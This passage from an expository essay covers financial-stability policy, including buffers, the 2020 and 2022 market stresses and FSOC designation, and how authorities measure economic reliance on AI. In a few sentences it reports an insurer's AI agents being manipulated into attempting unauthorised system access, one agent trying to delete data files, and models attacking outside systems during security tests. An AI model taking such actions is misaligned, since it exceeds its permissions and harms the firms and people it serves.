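Three months later, on 11 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the committee cut the buffer rate to zero, which it said could support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. The Federal Reserve had kept its buffer at zero throughout the preceding expansion, so it had nothing to release. Britain has since returned to 2%, and several other European countries now also keep a buffer in ordinary times.

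This approach partly solves the problem of uncertain indicators. If an authority raises the buffer only when an indicator signals danger, a missed signal leaves banks with no buffer. Keeping a buffer in normal times reduces the harm from a missed signal, but banks bear the cost of the extra capital every year.

The surcharge is permanent for the largest banks. Each November the FSB publishes a list of globally systemic banks, based on the Basel Committee's scores. The 2025 list had 29 banks, and JPMorgan Chase had the highest surcharge, at 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. The list has no legal force, but national supervisors have put the surcharges into binding rules. International agreements can therefore lead to binding requirements without a treaty, at least where governments have just paid to rescue large banks and want to avoid paying again.

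### The rush for cash in March 2020

When governments began closing their economies in March 2020, companies and investors wanted cash. They first sold risky assets, then also US government bonds, which investors normally buy when they are frightened. Hedge funds had borrowed heavily to profit from small price differences between these bonds and related contracts, and they had to sell too. Dealers struggled to handle so many sales, and prices in the world's most important bond market became unreliable.

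Investors also withdrew large sums from American money market funds. These funds make short-term loans to banks, companies and governments, and let investors withdraw money every day. If too many withdraw at once, a fund may have to sell its loans when there are few buyers. The Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of government bonds within about a month and lent money to banks so that they could buy assets from the funds.

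The weakness of money market funds was already known from 2008, when a run on one fund after Lehman Brothers failed spread to others until the Treasury guaranteed them. In November 2012 the Financial Stability Oversight Council proposed to recommend stricter rules to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the funds. The Commission adopted its own reform in 2014. Among other things, it let certain funds charge for withdrawals or stop them if easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total.

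The rule was meant to stop runs, but it gave investors a reason to start one. Suppose a fund has 100 in assets, of which 35 are easy to sell. If investors withdraw 8 and the fund pays them from this reserve, the reserve falls to 27 out of 92, or 29%, and the fund may refuse further withdrawals. An investor who sees the reserve at 35% therefore has a good reason to withdraw before the others do. In March 2020, funds closer to the limit had larger withdrawals.

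In this case an authority acted on a warning, and its action made the next run worse. The Commission removed the link between the reserve and the restrictions in 2023. The FSB had already agreed on proposals for all its members in 2021. When it later reviewed members' progress, it found that progress was uneven and left assessing whether the measures work until 2026.

Banks held up much better than the funds, partly because they had more capital. But governments were paying wages, guaranteeing loans and supporting borrowers on an enormous scale, so the episode doesn't show how banks would have coped with the recession alone. Banks also tended to avoid using the buffers they still had, perhaps because investors might have seen doing so as a sign of weakness.

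### The British pension funds in 2022

A traditional British pension scheme promises payments decades ahead. When long-term interest rates fall, it needs more money today to meet the same promise. The scheme can protect itself by holding long-term government bonds, known as gilts, whose prices rise when rates fall. Many schemes lacked the money to buy all the gilts they needed and also invest in shares, so they borrowed to buy more gilts, often through specialised funds. The industry calls this liability-driven investment.

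Suppose such a fund uses 30 of its own money and borrows 60 to buy 90 of gilts. If the price of its gilts falls by about 20% for each percentage point that yields rise, a one-point rise costs it 18. It then has 12 of its own money and gilts worth 72, so the ratio of its assets to its capital has doubled from three to six. If yields rise by 1.6 points in total, it loses almost 29 of its original 30.

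The fund's lenders demand more cash or collateral long before that. The pension scheme may be in no danger of failing, since higher yields also reduce the present value of the pensions it owes, but it has to find the cash within days. Many small schemes invested through pooled funds and could not send money that quickly. The funds therefore had to sell gilts, which pushed yields up again.

This happened after the British government announced large unfunded tax cuts on 23 September 2022. Yields on 30-year gilts rose by about 1.6 percentage points within days, far more than the funds had prepared for. On 28 September the Bank of England promised to buy gilts, and it had bought £19.3 billion of them by mid-October.

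In 2018, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined pension funds' borrowing and use of derivatives, including the sudden demands for cash that a rise in interest rates could cause. It called for closer monitoring but set no limits. The Pensions Regulator surveyed large schemes about their borrowing the following year. The committee had therefore identified the risk four years before the 2022 crisis, much as IMF staff had noticed unusual American mortgages in April 2006.

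The scenarios considered were not severe enough, the same fault Haldane had found in banks' stress tests, and no authority had both the duty and the power to act. The committee could direct the bank regulators but could only make recommendations to the Pensions Regulator, whose job was to protect pensions rather than the financial system. Many of the funds were legally based in Ireland and Luxembourg, outside the reach of British regulators.

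Authorities acted once the damage was visible. In March 2023 the Financial Policy Committee recommended that the funds be able to survive a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points, and the Pensions Regulator issued guidance the next month. In April 2024 the Irish and Luxembourg authorities required the funds they oversee to withstand a rise of three percentage points. These measures needed no new economic knowledge, so the authorities could probably have taken them after 2018 if one of them had felt responsible.

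### Do the tools work?

The best-supported finding is that macroprudential tools slow borrowing somewhat. *The Use and Effectiveness of Macroprudential Policies* (Cerutti, Claessens and Laeven, 2017) covers 119 countries from 2000 to 2013. Countries that used the tools more had slower credit growth, especially in lending to households. The effect was weaker in countries with more developed and open financial systems. People in those countries also borrowed more from abroad, which suggests that some borrowers were avoiding the rules. The tools also helped less during busts.

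Governments usually tighten rules when credit is growing fast, which makes the tools look less effective in such comparisons than they are. The finding that credit nevertheless grew more slowly is therefore fairly convincing, but it does not show that the countries had fewer crises.

Spain's experience shows that buffers can be too small to protect banks. From 2000 its central bank required banks to set money aside for future losses each time they made a loan, and the amounts grew in good years. In February 2009 Gieve praised this system, which had not prevented a property boom but had given the banks reserves of more than 1% of their total assets. Three years later Spain needed European money to rescue some of those banks, because the losses were many times larger than the reserves.

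The reserves still did some good. *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply* (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2017) compared loans to the same companies from banks that the rules had affected differently. During the crisis, a buffer one percentage point larger raised lending to companies by about nine points. This is a good comparison because a company's own troubles would affect its borrowing from all its banks. However, the study does not measure how large a buffer a country needs to get through a severe bust.

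### Designating firms in the United States

The United States created the power to designate non-banks in response to AIG, an insurer that the government had to rescue in September 2008 and that no regulator had properly supervised as a whole. In 2013 and 2014 the Financial Stability Oversight Council designated AIG, the insurers Prudential and MetLife, and GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a judge overturned its designation, partly because the council had not considered the cost to the company or how likely the company was to get into financial trouble. Between 2016 and 2018 the council released the other three, including GE Capital, which had sold most of its business. It has not designated a non-bank since.

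The *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) by CIGFO, a group of government inspectors, found that the council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its own rules required it to meet every three months. The council explained that it had not selected any company for designation and that two other committees kept looking for threats. The inspectors accepted this and suggested changing the rules so that the committee meets only when a company is under detailed review. That is a reasonable administrative change, but the period included the panic of March 2020 and the failure of Archegos, and neither led to a designation review.

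Firms also cannot be sure what standard the council will apply, because it has kept changing its guidance since the first version in 2012. The council made designation harder in 2019 under Donald Trump, easier in 2023 under Joe Biden, and in March 2026 voted unanimously to propose making it harder again, according to the U.S. Treasury. The law firm Debevoise writes in *Back to the Future* (2026) that the proposal would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation".

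Under the proposal, the council would first look for risky activities across the whole market and ask the responsible regulators to deal with them, in some cases requesting a written reply by a deadline. It would consider a single firm only if this did not work, and would then suggest steps that the firm or its regulators could take to avoid designation. It would estimate how likely the firm was to fail, and designate it only if the expected benefits justified the costs. The possible harm would have to include "severe damage" to the wider economy, whereas under the 2023 framework it was enough that events could substantially impair the financial system's ability to support the economy.

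There is a good case for starting with activities. If many funds share a weakness, as money market funds did, designating one of them may just move business to its competitors. But the approach relies on other regulators to act. The 2012 recommendations on money market funds led to a flawed rule, and no regulator had authority over all of Archegos's trades. Designation was supposed to help where no regulator is responsible, and the proposal would slow it down.

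A more basic problem is that the comparison of costs and benefits depends on the firm's chance of failure, which is too small for anyone to estimate reliably. Suppose a firm's failure would cost the economy $500 billion, and designation would halve the chance of failure but cost the firm $300 million a year. If the chance is 0.5% a year, designation prevents an average of $1.25 billion of damage annually, far more than it costs. If the council estimates the chance at 0.05%, the benefit is only $125 million and the firm remains undesignated. Failure also looks least likely in a boom. AIG had a high credit rating until the day before its rescue.

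The council would also treat obstacles to economic growth, including burdensome regulation, as possible risks to financial stability. This has some merit, since people and companies repay their debts more easily in a growing economy. But restraint is most useful during a credit boom, when growth is usually strong and a body told to protect growth will find restraint hardest to recommend.

In July 2026 the council discussed the public comments and said it was still working towards final guidance (FSOC, 2026). At its meeting on 29 September it described the financial system as resilient and poised to support growth (Newsroom America, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*, 2026). It also approved a $9.3 million budget for the coming year.

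### Looser rules in 2025 and 2026

Authorities have also been easing other rules. In November 2025 American regulators loosened the leverage ratio, a basic limit on borrowing, for the largest banks. The next month Britain's Financial Policy Committee lowered its estimate of the banking system's capital needs from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets. In August 2026 two American bank regulators finalised standards directing examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*).

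Some of these changes may be sensible. Examiners who spend less time on paperwork can spend more on a bank's actual risks, and very strict bank rules push lending towards private credit funds, about which authorities know less. But the changes come after a long period without a severe banking crisis, when it is easy to underestimate the importance of bank capital. The FSB has responded by consulting on principles for governments that are revising their rules. These should help keep regulation effective and efficient, according to the FSB's *Reports to the G20*.

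The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 elections has changed the outlook for American financial oversight, according to Law360's *Blue Congress, Red Regulators*. The new Congress can question the regulators and delay new laws. But it does not vote on the designation guidance, and the council cannot designate any firm without the Treasury Secretary's consent.

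## How financial authorities monitor AI now

Financial authorities have begun to apply macroprudential surveillance to AI. In 2024 the FSB described several ways AI could endanger the financial system, and South Africa, as G20 president, asked it how authorities could monitor these risks. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the FSB's response, draws on a survey that authorities in 19 jurisdictions answered in early 2025. The FSB concluded that most of these authorities were collecting data on AI adoption, but their monitoring was "still at an early stage".

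### What authorities collect

The FSB's 2024 report had identified four main vulnerabilities, and authorities know much more about some than about others:

- Financial firms may depend on a few outside suppliers of AI. Many authorities ask firms whether they use such suppliers, but only a few ask how critical the services are.
- Firms with similar models or data may buy and sell at the same time. Few authorities collect anything on this.
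- AI may help attackers, or give them new ways into a firm's systems. Many authorities collect reports of cyber incidents, but it can be hard to tell which of them involved AI.
- Firms may act on wrong outputs that nobody can explain. Many authorities ask firms how they check and govern their models.

The FSB also discussed fraud, disinformation and misaligned AI, meaning systems that depart from the standards their developers or users set. The FSB had difficulty naming any specific indicator for misalignment.

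Authorities get most of their information from surveys of firms. Just over a third of the supervisors have formal reporting on AI. Fewer than half of the authorities collect data every year, and none do so more often, which is slow for a technology that changes within months. Participation is usually voluntary, so the firms that answer may differ from those that don't. Firms also disagree about definitions. After buying and adapting a model, one bank will call it a third-party model and another will call it its own. The reported share of third-party AI therefore depends partly on how firms read the question.

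The US Census Bureau publishes figures every two weeks on whether companies use AI. These show that securities and investment firms use it more often than lenders and insurers. But the survey covers the largest financial institutions unevenly, and it measures adoption rather than reliance. The FSB also suggests tracking AI patents and AI-related jobs. Such figures would show that a bank was hiring AI engineers, but not whether it had let go of the last people who could assess a loan by hand.

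Similar behaviour in markets is the hardest of the four to measure. The FSB acknowledged that there are no direct indicators yet, such as a measure of how AI models interact. Authorities could count how many firms use each popular model, but this would show only that firms might act alike. Studying what happens when an AI service stops is more promising. The FSB cites a 2024 working paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This comes closer to measuring reliance than any adoption survey does. However, traders can wait out a brief outage, so these results are weak evidence of what they would do if the service disappeared for a month.

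### The layers behind a bank's AI

Suppose a bank's staff use an AI assistant to answer customers. The FSB describes a five-layer AI supply chain, and the assistant is the top layer. It runs on a pre-trained model, often from another company, that was trained on very large sets of data. The model runs on computers that the bank or its supplier rents from a cloud company, and those computers need specialised chips.

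The FSB considers chips the most concentrated layer of the AI supply chain, and a few global companies also dominate cloud services. Entering the market for pre-trained models is also expensive. A bank that uses an AI assistant may have a contract only with the company that sells it, and know little about the layers below. Some technology companies now offer chips, cloud services and models together. Buying them together can be cheaper and work better, but the customer then finds it harder to replace one part without replacing the others.

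A bank can avoid some of this dependence by using an open-weight model, whose learned parameters are public. It can keep a copy on its own computers, so the developer cannot simply switch the model off. But if many banks use the same model, they will all still be exposed to its errors.

### Four questions about a supplier

The FSB judges whether dependence on an AI supplier threatens the whole financial system using four criteria from its earlier guidance on outside suppliers. A service is critical if its failure could seriously damage a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet important legal duties. Concentration is the extent to which firms rely on the same few suppliers, and substitutability is how easily they could switch to another. The FSB combines these three criteria to judge systemic relevance, which is whether a failure would affect many institutions or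 the wider system.

In a hypothetical banking system, four banks hold all the assets. Each relies on AI to block fraudulent payments, which is a critical operation.

| Bank | Share of assets | Model supplier | Cloud company | Time needed to change supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | X | 1 | 12 months |
| B | 30% | Y | 1 | 3 months |
| C | 20% | Z | 1 | 3 months |
| D | 10% | X | 2 | 1 month |

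Supplier X supports two of the four critical services, at banks with 50% of the assets. If it failed, bank D could replace it in a month, but bank A, with 40% of the assets, would need a year. Cloud company 1, one layer below the model suppliers, supports banks with 90% of the assets. An authority that asked only about model suppliers would see a fairly diverse market, with three suppliers for four banks, and miss this larger danger.

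The FSB proposes indicators for each criterion. The last column of the next table compares a selection of them with what its members reported.

| Criterion | Indicator | Can authorities calculate it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party use | Share of AI applications from outside suppliers | Yes, where they survey firms |
| Third-party use | Share of other bought-in software that relies on AI | Hardly, because firms know little about their suppliers' suppliers |
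| Criticality | Number of critical AI applications | In a few places, from firms' own ratings |
| Concentration | Suppliers' market shares in finance | Roughly, where surveys ask firms to name their main suppliers |
| Concentration | Number of critical services that depend on one supplier | Only where firms report who supplies their critical applications |
| Substitutability | Cost and performance of competing models | Yes, from public rankings |
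| Substitutability | Time and cost of switching | Little evidence that anyone assesses this in depth |
| Systemic relevance | Share of the sector's assets at firms whose critical operations use outside AI | Only with data on criticality that few authorities have |

The indicators that authorities can calculate today mostly describe how widely firms use AI and what is on the market. Authorities lack indicators of how much damage a failure would do. Most surveys also leave out AI suppliers, which know best how many banks they serve, and financial regulators have no authority over many of these suppliers.

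Even a complete set of these indicators would leave out fallback capacity. All four indicators that the FSB lists for substitutability concern the market for AI and the cost of changing suppliers, and none covers a return to human work. Suppose bank A still has enough trained staff to check most suspicious payments by hand. If it dismissed them all, every figure in the table of banks would stay the same, but a failure of supplier X would become far more dangerous. Under the FSB's definition of criticality, a service can become more critical as a firm's reliance on it grows, so the definition could account for the loss of these staff. But somebody would have to ask the bank how many of them remain.

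### What the surveys have found

The most detailed public figures the FSB found come from surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of British financial firms. Outside suppliers provided 33% of AI uses in British finance in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. When firms named their main model suppliers, the top three accounted for 44% of the names, up from 18%. The top three cloud companies had about three-quarters of the cloud market. Firms ranked dependence on critical outside suppliers second, after cybersecurity, among the risks AI posed to the financial system.

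Firms rated only about 16% of the uses from outside suppliers as highly important to their business. Since 33% of AI uses came from outside suppliers, roughly one in twenty was both external and highly important. This is reassuring, but like Kroszner's figure for subprime mortgages, it does not show where the damage would fall. Each firm also rated importance only to its own business. A fraud filter may seem minor to each of fifty banks because each could cope if only its own filter failed, but criminals would get away with much more fraud if all fifty failed together.

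Surveys in other countries are less detailed but also show reliance on outside AI suppliers. In Switzerland, over 90% of the firms that used AI in 2024 used chatbots from AI companies, and many smaller institutions relied entirely on outside suppliers. Many Japanese firms also used suppliers' products, and some chose open-source alternatives to limit their dependence.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) thought financial firms were adopting generative AI (which produces text, images or code) cautiously and seemed to make limited use of it in critical operations. It first made that judgement in 2024, and the survey figures are from the same year, so they are poor evidence of how much firms rely on AI now.

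### AI and the known sources of systemic risk

Surveys can show which systems firms use, but authorities also need to know how those systems could cause a crisis. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, summarise a report on this that they wrote for the European Systemic Risk Board in December 2025. They start from five known sources of systemic risk: common exposures, links between firms, services that are hard to replace, high debt, and funding that investors can withdraw faster than a firm can sell its assets. They then ask how each of five features of AI could make these worse:

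- Concentration turns a few suppliers into hubs on which many firms depend. High costs of entry and switching make those suppliers hard to replace.
- Uniform models lead firms to take similar risks and react to shocks in similar ways.
- Systems that are hard to monitor can hide indirect exposures until a crisis reveals them.
- Overreliance leads users to follow a model's output blindly and stop looking at other information.
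- Speed makes firms' reactions to a shock more abrupt and harder to stop.

When banks with common exposures use the same model, risk can grow without any single bank becoming less careful. Suppose ten banks use AI to assess commercial property loans, and each model has a 10% chance of seriously underestimating the risk. If the banks use separate models whose errors are unrelated, on average one bank will make the mistake, and the chance that five or more make it is about 0.16%, or one in 600. If all ten use the same model, the average is still one, but there is a 10% chance that every bank makes the mistake at once.

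A supervisor inspecting one bank would find the same 10% chance of error in both cases. But in the second case, all ten banks may lend too much to property developers. When the supplier corrects the model, all ten learn on the same day that their loans are riskier than they thought. They all stop lending and try to sell at once, which can start a spiral of forced sales like the one in 2008.

Real banks fall somewhere between these extremes. They add their own data, employees overrule some decisions, and even separately developed models may make similar mistakes. The problem is not entirely new. Cecchetti and colleagues compare it to lenders' existing dependence on a few credit-scoring models, and the Financial Stability Forum's secretariat warned about similar risk models in 2005. Authorities have no measurement of how closely the errors of different banks' AI systems match, so they cannot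 tell whether finance is closer to the first case or the second.

Of the AI features that Cecchetti and colleagues discuss, overreliance is the closest to the slow loss of human capacity. They add that trust in AI can vanish quickly, since people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it fail. A bank could therefore depend heavily on a model for years and then suddenly stop using it, with nothing to replace it. They classify complete reliance on AI as a potential feature rather than an existing one, and warn that it could leave finance dependent on the preferences of AI suppliers, which may differ from society's. Their warning is a small-scale version of the concern about gradual disempowerment.

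Cecchetti and colleagues recommend, as the most urgent step, that regulators recalibrate capital and liquidity requirements for the speed, scope and scale of AI. This would help with the property loans. It would do less for a bank whose fraud filter has failed, because capital can cover the stolen money without preventing further theft. They recognise that concentrated suppliers and uniform models may require changes beyond the current rules for banks, and they also propose using competition and consumer protection policy. They identify plausible mechanisms but do not estimate how likely or how large any of them is.

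### Advice to firms in 2026

In June 2026 the FSB moved from monitoring to advice with a consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It published the final version on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the FSB's 12 practices, which are voluntary. Four concern firm-wide governance, and the other eight cover managing AI, from choosing a system to using it daily. For example, the FSB advises firms to keep records of where they use AI, match human supervision to the risk, and consider how concentrated their suppliers are and how the business would continue without them.

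After the consultation, the FSB added material on documentation, transparency, outside suppliers and AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. In one of its case studies, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

The final version also names deskilling as a risk, meaning that staff may lose the ability to do work that AI has taken over. But the FSB's advice is mainly microprudential. All ten banks in the property example could follow every practice, test the same model carefully and still make the same mistake. Record-keeping could matter more for the whole system if authorities collected and combined the records, which would give them much of the data that the 2025 indicators require.

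### Cyber risk comes first

Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, gave AI a prominent place in the August 2026 letter in which he warned of a disorderly market correction. According to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*, his previous two letters had focused instead on subjects such as the Middle East conflict and private credit. He called the effect of frontier AI (the most capable models) on cyber risk the most immediate concern. Seers reported for Reuters that he thought AI could change the speed, scale and economics of an attack, and that many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models.

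The letter followed several incidents in which AI models attacked outside computer systems without permission during security tests (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’ to global financial*). Bailey asked financial firms and technology companies to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". He also asked governments to support the safe release of models. The FSB said it was considering what it could do about these problems "within its mandate and expertise".

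Bailey warned that the financial sector's reliance on a handful of technology companies could undermine confidence in the whole market. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) notes that he was also concerned about AI companies and cloud providers investing in each other, because such links could spread losses. But he treated dependence mainly as something that could make a sudden shock worse. A gradual loss of skills would do harm even without an attack or market crash, because banks would become less able to notice when their AI was wrong.

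Financial authorities have good reasons to put cyber risk ahead of deskilling. An attack could come tomorrow, and they already have incident reports, security tests and staff who understand the subject, while deskilling takes years and nobody has agreed how to measure it. But the two risks are connected, because an attack on a supplier does more damage if its customers can no longer work without it. Ordinary faults can expose the same weakness. *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*, a speech by an FSB official, describes how a Google Cloud failure in London disrupted payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at the financial company Revolut, as well as services at several other institutions.

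Bailey's October letter still listed AI as a risk, alongside volatile government bond markets and private credit. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that the safe adoption of AI across the financial system will remain an important part of the FSB's agenda in 2027.

### Where the mandate ends

That agenda covers only finance. The FSB noted in its 2024 report that AI might eventually change the structure of markets, the wider economy and energy use, but it left these subjects out of its 2025 monitoring report because their implications for financial stability were still unclear. This limit is sensible for a financial body, but it means nobody at the FSB is responsible for asking whether hospitals or tax offices could still work without AI.

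The FSB suggested that financial authorities share information with other authorities in their own countries. Financial authorities also have a financial reason to monitor AI use outside the firms they oversee. If hundreds of a bank's business customers depend on the same AI supplier, that supplier's failure could make many of them miss loan payments at the same time. The bank would be heavily exposed to the supplier even if it had never used the supplier's products. The FSB's indicators would not show this exposure, because they count only the AI that financial firms use themselves.

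## Indicators of economy-wide reliance on AI

Officials misread the credit figures before 2008, but they had the right kind of data, a record going back decades of how much money households and firms owed. A survey that asked households only whether they had a mortgage would have missed much of the American borrowing boom, because many people who already had one borrowed more against the same house. Most statistics on AI in 2026 resemble that survey. They count the firms and workers that use AI but reveal little about how much work would stop without it.

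### Official business surveys

The most frequent official series comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, the bureau samples 1.2 million businesses, divides them into groups of 200,000, and surveys each group every 12 weeks. A two-week round at the end of 2025 brought in about 20,000 responses.

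In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of American businesses with employees used AI in at least one business function, up from 17.3% in mid-November 2025. These figures come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which the consultancy Kent Applied updates from U.S. Census Bureau releases. Large firms use AI more. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged six survey rounds up to early October and got 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, against 21 to 24% for the size groups with fewer than 50. Use also varies by industry, and in May the rate was about 40% in the information sector, 34% in finance and insurance and 14% in retail, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

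The bureau has changed the question twice, and the figures from before and after the first change are not directly comparable. From September 2023 it asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of businesses saying yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% by late 2025. The bureau then asked about AI use in "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 18%. In October 2026, following an executive order, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI", adding that this was formerly called AI. The new name seems to have made little difference so far, since the share went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%.

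A more detailed supplement to the survey covers 15 business functions and changes such as new training or workflows. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, analyses the answers from November 2025 to January 2026. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66% used it only to help people with their tasks. This is the best official evidence that reliance was still shallow that winter. But a firm that uses AI in only one function may still be unable to operate without it, and the share of firms using AI has grown by more than a third since then.

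Other American surveys produce very different rates for almost the same month. Allen compares three of them. (Large language models are the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

| What the survey counts | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | Business Trends and Outlook Survey, December 2025 | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | 41% |
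| Workers whose employer uses large language models | Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | 54% |
| Workers whose employer uses any AI | Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | 78% |

Most of the difference probably comes from what each survey counts. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers. If only these firms used AI, adoption would be 0.9% in a survey that counts firms and 56% in one weighted by employment. The wording of the questions and what respondents know also affect the results. About a tenth of respondents to the Census survey say they do not know whether their business uses AI, and managers may feel some pressure to report that it does. An official could cite a credible figure to describe AI use as either marginal or nearly universal.

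Eurostat, the EU's statistical agency, surveys AI use once a year among businesses with at least ten employees. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that 20% of them used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024 and 7.7% in 2021. The rate ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. The most common use was analysing written language, at 11.8% of businesses. The survey records which kinds of AI a business uses but not how much it depends on them, so a business that tried a translation tool counts the same as one that could not answer its post without one.

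AI adoption can be widespread even where use is light. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of the firms used AI, but that the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, which suggests that most of these firms could have given up AI at the time without much trouble. Hours of use are still a poor measure of reliance, because a bank may depend constantly on a program that blocks fraudulent payments even if no employee ever opens it.

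### Payments and usage records

Private companies hold records that do not depend on survey answers. Ramp, an American company that handles corporate spending, checks each month whether its business customers paid for an AI product. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the more than 85,000 businesses in Ramp's sample did so in September 2026. It compares this figure with a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said that their organisation regularly used AI. More than a third of those respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, so the survey is a poor guide to ordinary firms.

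A payment is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer, but Ramp's customers may not resemble American businesses generally. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that the index also misses free tools, AI features inside other software, and how intensively a business uses what it buys. AI inside other software may be the most serious omission, because a firm can come to depend on it without deciding to buy AI.

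AI companies have better data than anyone else on how people use their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, regularly publishes a study of this called the Economic Index. For the January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026), Claude answered a fixed set of questions about each anonymised conversation, such as how complex the task was and how much freedom the user gave the model. Anthropic also matches conversations to O*NET, an American list of the tasks that make up each occupation. It can then calculate "observed exposure", the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude.

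In March, Anthropic (2026) reported on a million conversations from one week in February. People had by then used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of jobs. This figure measures how widely AI has spread across kinds of work, but not how many people in each job use it. Accounting, for example, could meet the one-quarter threshold whether one accountant in a hundred used Claude or all of them did.

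Two of the measures come closer to reliance. One is autonomy, which Anthropic's classifier rates from 1 to 5. In June, Anthropic (2026) found that autonomy averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a tool in which the model works through long tasks on its own, than in its chat and office products. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more of the same tasks. Writing a blog post by chat typically took 13 exchanges, while the typical session in Claude Code contained a single instruction. Someone who has only ever given one instruction has had less practice at writing the post, but may still be able to write it.

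The other is a rating of whether a person could do the task without AI. Between November 2025 and February 2026 the rating fell slightly, meaning that people were bringing Claude tasks a little harder to do alone. No other regular series comes as close to measuring fallback capacity, but the rating describes people in general. For example, a person could assess an insurance claim without AI, but the insurer may no longer employ anyone who has done it.

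These data have other weaknesses. They cover one supplier, leave out customers who reach Claude through a cloud company, and depend on Claude's own classifications. Anthropic, which publishes them, also sells Claude. In June it added a survey of about 9,700 users. Of these, 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Most respondents said they were learning more with AI, but Anthropic acknowledged that this did not rule out a loss of skills.

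Anthropic has also studied its own workforce, an extreme case of a firm that has organised itself around AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The six-to-one ratio overstates reliance, since much of the agents' work might never have been done without them and an hour of it may be worth less than an hour of a person's. The reading time is more informative because it indicates how much of the output people could still check, and any organisation with good records could calculate it.

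### An illustrative measure of exposure

A measure of reliance needs to combine how much work uses AI, how important that work is and what would happen without the AI. The simplest way to do this is to multiply the three. The following formula is only an illustration, which no authority uses:

exposure = share of tasks using AI × share of those that are critical × (1 − fallback capacity)

Suppose 60% of an economy's tasks use AI and half of those are critical, such as paying benefits or reading hospital scans. At first, people could still do 80% of this critical work without AI. Exposure is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06, so 6% of all tasks are critical tasks that would stop if the AI failed.

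Over the next few years, experienced staff retire, nobody replaces them, and fallback capacity falls to 20%. Exposure rises to 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24. An adoption survey would show 60% at both dates, although four times as much critical work would now stop.

Current statistics cover the first part of the formula roughly and the other two hardly at all:

| Part of the formula | Closest existing figures | What they leave out |
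|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks using AI | Census figures on business functions and Anthropic's figures on tasks | The census counts firms rather than tasks, and Anthropic sees only its own users |
| Share of those that are critical | Ratings by financial firms in a few countries | Almost everything outside finance |
| Fallback capacity | Anthropic's rating of whether a person could do the task alone | Whether an organisation still has such people |

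The formula also doesn't show how lost capacity would be spread across services. An exposure of 0.15 could mean that every critical service would keep half its capacity, or that half of the services would carry on normally and the other half would stop. Most people would consider the second case much worse if hospitals were among the services that stopped. An authority would therefore need figures for each service as well as the total.

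The formula also omits how long recovery takes. An office that can return to manual work within a day is in a better position than one that needs six months, even if both eventually reach 80%. Organisations may also be counting on the same fallback. If twenty hospitals all plan to hire the same agency's radiologists during an outage, each can truthfully report a high capacity that will not exist when they all need it. The Bank of England found a similar conflict in 2024, when several funds planned to borrow more from their banks than the banks intended to lend.

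Statistical offices could collect some of the missing data at low cost. The Census Bureau already surveys hundreds of thousands of businesses and could ask how much of their work they could continue during a month without AI. The answers would probably be too optimistic, since few managers have tried working that way, but a decline in the reported share over several years would still be informative.

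### Concentrated suppliers and shared errors

Exposure becomes more dangerous if many organisations would lose their AI at the same time. Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. For three suppliers with 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, it is:

50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800

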